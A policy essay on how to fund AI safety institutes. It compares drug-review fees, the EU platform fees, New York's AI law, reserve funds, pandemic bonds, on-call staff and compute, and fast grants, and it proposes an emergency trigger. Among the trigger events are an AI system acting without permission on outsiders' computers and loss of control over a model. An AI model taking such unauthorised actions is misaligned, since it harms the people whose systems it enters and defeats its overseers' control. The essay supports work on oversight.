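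Review times fell by a third within a few years, according to Cantor's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992* (1997). Congress's auditors, the GAO, found in *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) that the FDA had increased its medical and scientific reviewers by about 77 percent. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. For priority drugs, those that promise a significant benefit over existing ones, it fell from 20 months to six, according to HealthDay's *FDA Approving, Recalling Drugs at a Faster Pace* (2002). But approval times for standard drugs with a new active ingredient rose from about 13 months in 1998 to 20 months by 2001.

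Researchers still disagree about whether faster reviews made drugs less safe. GAO compared withdrawals from the market in two ways and got very different results. Pharma Manufacturing's *Study suggests that PDUFA's expedited process encourages approval of dangerous drugs* reports a later comparison of "black box" warnings, the FDA's most serious kind.

| Measure | Earlier drugs | Later drugs |
|---|---|---|
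| Withdrawn for safety: eight years before the law and eight years after | 3.10% | 3.47% |
| Withdrawn for safety: approved 1993–1996 and 1997–2000 | 1.56% | 5.34% |
| Black box warning: released before and after the law | 21.2% | 26.7% |

The first comparison amounts to one extra withdrawal for every 270 drugs. The second looks alarming, but the FDA objected that a handful of withdrawals can change the rate for a four-year period. GAO accepted that the numbers were small but stood by its analysis.

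None of these comparisons shows that speed was the cause, since the drugs themselves also changed. The economist Mary Olson linked faster reviews to more serious adverse reactions but added that the drugs' benefits have to count too, according to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*. Other economists found more adverse events when drugs were more novel and when companies launched them sooner in the United States. After accounting for both factors, they found no link between adverse events and review time.

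If rushed reviews did cause harm, the target review times are a more likely cause than the fees. An AI law could charge companies for oversight without guaranteeing them a quick decision. The American AI Security Act instead limits reviews to 60 days and, as far as reports of the bill show, charges no fee to pay for the reviewers.

The drug fees also affected the rest of the FDA. To stop Congress from replacing public money with fees, the law made the agency spend at least as much of its own appropriation on drug reviews as it had in 1992, adjusted for inflation. But from 1994 to 2001 Congress did not fund staff pay rises, so the agency took the money from other work, and food and medical devices got a smaller share of its budget. CAISI could have the same effect on the rest of NIST, which is one reason to protect NIST's budget as well as CAISI's.

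More money didn't stop reviewers from leaving, either. Their workload rose after Congress renewed the law in 1997 with shorter deadlines, and they left at higher rates than people in comparable jobs elsewhere in government.

By 2014 drug companies were paying $760 million a year in fees, more than 60 percent of what the FDA's drug centre spent on reviews, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills (2014), a drug-safety newsletter. A single company can't withhold its fees over a decision it dislikes, so fees are safer than the model credits that AI companies give to public laboratories. But Congress has to renew the drug fees every five years, and the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry before each renewal, which gives the industry as a whole a good deal of influence over how its regulator works.

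The fees also depend on the annual spending laws. In a shutdown, the FDA can use fees it has already collected but can't accept new applications that require a fee. Some American regulators avoid this dependence. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024. In 2025, the bureau's acting head declined to request a payment, and Congress cut the maximum it could draw by almost half. The safest rule would therefore pay the institute whether or not its director asks.

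### Charging by revenue

Since 2023 the European Commission has charged the largest online platforms and search engines a yearly fee for supervising them under the Digital Services Act. It estimates its costs and divides them among the companies by each service's monthly users in the EU. No company pays more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide profit for the previous year. Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). Its 2023 profit was about $39 billion, so its cap was roughly $20 million.

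Under the cap, a platform that makes a loss pays nothing, even if it has 100 million users and creates a lot of work for the Commission. AI developers can lose money for years while they grow, so a fee on their profits might raise very little just when oversight needs to expand.

A 0.05 percent fee on AI companies' revenue would raise $50 million a year if the industry took in $100 billion. That is almost twice the cost of the Institute for Progress's limited version of CAISI and 60 percent of the cost of its $84 million equipped version. Funding the equipped version in full would take a fee of 0.084 percent. If profit were a tenth of revenue, a 0.05 percent fee on profit would raise only $5 million. A company with $1 billion in revenue would pay $500,000 under the 0.05 percent revenue fee, about the cost of employing one and a half specialists at CAISI.

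On 10 September 2025 the General Court annulled the Commission's decisions setting the EU fee for Meta and TikTok. The Commission had put its method for counting users in an annex to those decisions, but the court ruled that such an essential part of the fee belonged in a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025)). The judges found no fault with the duty to pay, and left the decisions in force for up to 12 months after the judgment became final so that the Commission could correct them.

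The ruling did little financial damage, and the Commission called it a formal correction. But it came 22 months after the decisions, and a new institute funded mainly by fees could hardly have repaid two years of income if the court had ordered it to. Lawmakers can reduce that risk by writing the fee formula into the law itself.

In an early test of fees on AI developers, New York will charge large developers fees to cover the full cost of administering its AI safety law from 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets out the provision. A company that doesn't pay owes a penalty equal to its missed payments. The law counts a frontier developer as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Smaller frontier developers also have to publish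 reports on their models and report serious incidents, but they don't pay the fee. An office within the state's financial regulator administers the law.

The fee will rise with the office's costs without a vote on each bill. But the provision calls for "pro rata shares" without specifying whether to measure them by revenue, users or something else. That could lead to a dispute like the one the Commission had with Meta.

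The fee also pays only for enforcing the law, not for general safety research. New York has opened a centre for independent evaluation at Binghamton University with $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Spread over five years, that would be $11 million a year, slightly more than CAISI's appropriation.

### Money held in reserve

A reserve fund holds money that officials can release in an emergency. Congress created the Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund in 2018, two years after the Obama administration had taken money from its Ebola programme to fight Zika. Health officials can use the fund once the health secretary declares an emergency or finds a serious risk of one.

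The US Department of Health and Human Services drew $105 million from the Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund for COVID-19 in early 2020, about a month before Congress passed its first emergency package. The reserve supplied about 1 percent as much as that $8.3 billion package, enough for early laboratory work and screening but not for a national response. A similar fund would do much more for AI safety, since a testing team needs far less money than a vaccination campaign.

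A reserve stops being useful if nobody refills it, and politicians looking for savings target unspent balances. Officials can also hesitate to use the money, because the first weeks of an emergency often look like a false alarm. An automatic trigger releases the money without waiting for them to decide, but a badly designed trigger can take longer than the officials would.

### Why the pandemic bonds paid late

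In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds to help poor countries during epidemics. If an outbreak met certain conditions, investors would lose some or all of their money and the countries would get it. Otherwise, investors would get it back in 2020 and keep the interest. Similar contracts with insurers raised the total cover to $425 million. The bonds' brochure promised payment within days of an outbreak, according to the Center for Global Development.

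The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) explains that the outbreak had to meet every condition. For a coronavirus, twelve weeks had to pass. The countries the scheme tracked had to report at least 250 deaths, with 20 or more in each of at least two countries. More than 20 percent of cases had to be confirmed, and case numbers had to be growing exponentially.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | China reports a cluster of pneumonia cases |
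| 30 January 2020 | The World Health Organization declares an international emergency |
| About 24 March | The twelve weeks end |
| 31 March | The outbreak first meets the growth condition |
| 17 April | The company that tracked cases confirms that every condition is met |
| 27 April | Donors divide the money among 64 countries |
| Mid-May | The first payments go out |
| 30 September | The last of the money arrives |

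The World Bank's pandemic bond scheme paid out $195.84 million, less than half of its cover, because one class of bonds and contracts mainly covered flu and released only a sixth of its value for a coronavirus. The average country got about $3 million. By the end of February, investors had received almost $100 million in interest, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank abandons pandemic bond instrument after disastrous Covid-19 response* (2020).

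The bonds' growth condition caused much of the delay. Meenan suggests in *The future of pandemic financing* that the designers chose a twelve-week period because early case counts are erratic. The company tracking the outbreak then needed two more weeks of data to calculate the growth rate. With slightly different case numbers, the bonds might not have paid at all.

The bonds had already failed to pay out for an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which killed more than 2,000 people from 2018 to 2020, because it never killed 20 in a second country. GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* accepts both failures but argues that earthquake bonds for Mexico and Peru worked better. An earthquake is easier to measure, because instruments record its strength and location within minutes.

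In the bonds' defence, the poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases of COVID-19, 0.6 percent of the world total, when the conditions for a payout were met. The money therefore came fairly early in their epidemics, though many cases there surely went uncounted. The payout also exceeded the $107.2 million that donors had paid for the insurance.

The scheme's other half, a pot of donors' cash that a committee could release at its discretion, worked faster. It paid $61.4 million for the Ebola response in Congo in 2018 and 2019, and the money moved within days of the committee approving a payment. But neither half could pay for preparation in a neighbouring country that had no cases yet.

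### A trigger for AI

The bonds had seven conditions, all of which had to be met. If each of seven independent conditions has a 90 percent chance of being met in time during a real emergency, the chance of meeting all seven is only 48 percent. If either of two independent conditions is enough and each has a 70 percent chance, the trigger works 91 percent of the time. It will also go off by mistake more often, so the first payment should be small and the rest should wait for confirmation, as with other staged funding.

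The FRONTIER Act, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's bill on frontier models, contains useful definitions for such a trigger. Developers would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", which includes the theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026)). The bill's threshold for catastrophic risk, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage, would be much too high for releasing money, since the attack on Hugging Face fell far below it.

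A workable trigger for an AI institute might look like this:

| | First payment | Second payment |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Any one of three events: an AI system acts without permission on outsiders' computers; somebody steals a frontier model's weights; a model passes a danger threshold that the institute published beforehand | A body outside the institute confirms the event, or the developer admits it |
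| Evidence | A credible report from a developer, victim or tester | Records that the outside body can check |
| Amount | $2 million | $8 million, at most once in six months |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 14 days |
| Use | Investigation, testing or preparation | The same |

The danger threshold has to be specific. For example, it could be met when a model completes a simulated attack on a company network, without human help, in at least three of ten attempts. Once most new models pass that test, passing no longer signals an emergency, so the institute should replace the test and the government should raise the regular budget to cover the extra work.

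This trigger would have released $2 million by 19 July 2026, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI's admission on 21 July would have released another $8 million by 4 August, 81 days before Britain announced new money for AISI. If the institute treated Anthropic's three hacks as one event, they would have released another $2 million, as would the attack on the Australian health statistics website. The total of $14 million in about three months would have exhausted a $10 million reserve.

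The design gives an institute a financial reason to find danger, so someone else has to confirm the larger payment. It could also tempt a developer to keep its model away from testers or to hide an attack. Penalties for failing to report incidents would help, and if a developer refuses access, the institute could spend reserve money on other ways of studying the model.

Governments that can borrow cheaply don't need to sell bonds to fund AI safety research. The World Bank's bond investors demanded interest and precise payout conditions because they could lose their money. A treasury that keeps $20 million in a reserve can use a simpler trigger for releasing it and accept an occasional false alarm.

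### Staff and compute on call

Money released by a trigger won't help much if hiring takes six months. Direct-hire powers let an American agency appoint people without the usual competitive ranking of applicants. These powers remove one obstacle, as does AISI's freedom to pay more than most of the civil service, but security clearances and notice periods still cause delays. The Federation of American Scientists recommends direct hiring along with higher federal pay scales and retention bonuses.

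NIST has a temporary power to hire critical technical experts, and Representative Lieu's American Leadership in AI Act would extend it from five years to seven (U.S. House of Representatives). The power seems to date from an August 2022 law. If so, without the extension it will expire in August 2027, when CAISI may still be filling the 34 posts in the administration's budget request.

An institute could also keep a list of outside specialists who already have clearances and signed contracts. Suppose it lists 40 people and pays each $1,500 a day for ten days of training and practice a year. That costs $600,000 a year, less than the cost of two full-time employees at the Institute for Progress's rate. If half are free in an emergency, the institute gains 20 people within days. It should draw them mainly from universities and national laboratories to limit conflicts of interest.

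The EU has a similar arrangement for cyberattacks. Its Cybersecurity Reserve, which has €36 million for three years, signs contracts in advance with security companies to help governments after a serious attack. If governments don't need all the emergency help, they can use the contracts for preparation instead. This is a better arrangement than the pandemic bonds because the contracts are useful even in a year with few serious attacks.

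Compute can also be kept on call. In March 2020 American agencies, companies and universities pooled their supercomputers for COVID-19 research within days, but only because the owners volunteered. An institute could instead pay a cloud company a yearly fee for the right to use 512 GPUs for 90 days at short notice. Running them all continuously would take 1.1 million GPU-hours and cost about $2.8 million at $2.50 per GPU-hour. The yearly fee might be $500,000, though it would depend on how often the company expected the institute to use the GPUs.

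The price of chip time should follow the market, because it tends to fall and a fixed price could soon be too high. The provider should not be a company whose models the institute tests. Tests that need a model's weights will still require a secure facility, which takes more than a year to plan and build, so an institute must start on it before an emergency.

### Grants with a clock

Outside researchers need quick decisions as well. Fast Grants, a private fund that the economist Tyler Cowen and the businessman Patrick Collison helped start in April 2020, promised COVID-19 researchers an answer within 48 hours, and its application form took less than half an hour. The fund received about 4,000 applications in the first week and eventually gave more than $50 million to some 260 projects. In its own survey, nearly two-thirds of recipients said their work would not have happened without the grant.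 Recipients are likely to overstate a grant's effects, but the fund did support early work on saliva tests and on trials of existing drugs.

It was easier for Fast Grants to decide quickly because it mostly funded established university scientists and did not have to account for public money. An AI institute could use two reviewers and decide within ten working days on projects of up to $200,000 each. It should pay in advance, since AISI's practice of paying after the work is done can exclude small groups. Larger projects would still go through a full competition.

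The fund should publish how long it takes from receiving an application to paying the money. A fund that starts counting only after it makes a shortlist can look quick even when applicants wait a long time. Publishing the share of applicants paid within 30 days would be more useful than publishing an average, which hides the worst delays. For example, if nine researchers wait ten days and one waits 200, the average is 29 days, which doesn't match anyone's experience.

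### What the current bills contain

Several American proposals include parts of these designs, but none seems to have a reserve fund or an automatic trigger for safety testing.

| Proposal | Regular money | Fee on developers | Staff and compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists' plan | Multi-year appropriation | None | Direct hiring, secure cluster, extra compute in a crisis |
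| H.R. 9363 | Permits $20m a year for six years | None reported | None reported |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Permits $100m a year for three years | None reported | Shared test facilities |
| American Leadership in AI Act | Permits $10m for one year | None for CAISI | Longer life for NIST's hiring power |
| FRONTIER Act | None reported | Covers the cost of registration | Companies pay for licensed outside assessors |
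| BRIDGE AI Act | None reported | None reported | Trial scheme for outside specialists at CISA |
| New York's law (enacted) | Not needed for enforcement | Covers all oversight costs | None |

The $100 million that Vedomosti reported comes from the June draft. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the draft would have authorised that sum for CAISI each year from 2027 to 2029. Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into 11 bills instead of introducing it as one, and H.R. 9363 includes only $20 million a year.

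The lower figure may reflect House procedure more than CAISI's needs. Besides the lack of a firm estimate, Obernolte's $100 million amendment faced a procedural limit that stopped the bill from authorising more than $20 million, Transformer reports. The bill calls for a study of whether CAISI should have more money and powers, which could supply the missing estimate. Obernolte said in September that House leaders could combine the bills and hold a vote in December, according to Saxena.

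The FRONTIER Act comes closest to creating a federal fee. It would charge developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. But the fee may cover only "the expenses of administering this subsection", meaning the register of developers (U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). Changing "subsection" to "Act" would let the fee also pay for reviewing incidents and licensing outside assessors. As written, the bill could reduce the money for oversight because it would override much of New York's law. The state could hardly charge for enforcing duties that no longer applied.

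The largest developers would also have to hire one of those licensed assessors, who would report at least every six months. This would bring in money without any vote, and the assessors' income would grow with the work. The main weakness is that each developer would choose and pay its own assessor. The bill tries to limit this with conflict-of-interest rules and by letting the government revoke an assessor's licence. A safer version would have the government assign assessors from a list and charge the developers.

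The EU's AI Act imposes no general supervisory fee on makers of general-purpose models, so the AI Office depends on the ordinary EU budget for its new posts. The Commission already charges platforms such a fee and has learned from litigation how to set one up. Extending the fee to AI models would probably be the simplest large improvement the EU could make, although it would require a change in the law.

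### A package for a mid-sized institute

Suppose a country wants an institute with 100 staff and a budget of $60 million in its first year. The legislature commits five years of funding, starting at $40 million and rising 3 percent a year, and lets the institute keep unspent money. Another $20 million comes from a 0.05 percent fee on the $40 billion that frontier developers earn from customers in the country. The law sets out the fee formula and exempts small companies and universities. The government also puts $20 million into a reserve at the start to pay for the trigger described above.

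| Yearly spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| 100 staff at $350,000 each, including employment costs | $35m |
| Fast grants and larger research projects | $10m |
| Contractors, equipment and secure premises | $8.9m |
| Compute for regular work, 2 million GPU-hours | $5m |
| 40 cleared specialists on call | $0.6m |
| Right to 512 extra chips for 90 days | $0.5m |
| Total | $60m |

If the institute uses $14 million of its reserve in a bad year, as it would have in 2026, the fee rises to 0.085 percent the next year to refill the reserve. Every developer shares this cost because charging only the company responsible for an incident, though it would seem fairer, would give that company another reason to hide the incident.

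Whether the package keeps up with the need for testing depends mostly on the fee. If that need grows by 20 percent a year, the institute will require about $124 million in its fifth year.

| Fifth-year scenario | Core budget | Fee | Share of need covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' revenue grows 40% a year | $45m | $77m | 98% |
| The same, but the fee may supply only half the budget | $45m | $45m | 72% |
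| Developers' revenue doesn't grow | $45m | $20m | 52% |
| No fee; the full $60m comes from the core budget | $68m | None | 54% |

In the first scenario the institute gets nearly all the money it needs, but companies pay 63 percent of its budget, about the same share as for American drug reviews. Limiting their share to half costs the institute $32 million a year. That is a lot of money to give up for independence, and the limit makes more sense if companies can influence how the institute works. If the law fixes the fee permanently and gives companies no say in setting targets, which drug companies do have, the institute can probably rely on them for more than half.

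The package would still need a rule like the FDA's to stop the government from cutting the core budget as the fee grows. It also would not make a company hand over an unreleased model.

A British government could set up most of this without a new law, but the fee would need one. In the United States, Congress would have to approve the five-year budget, the fee and the reserve. NIST could probably use its existing powers to start the list of cleared specialists, set up the compute contract and publish a timetable for grants. The specialists and the right to extra chips would cost $1.1 million a year, or 11 percent of CAISI's current appropriation.
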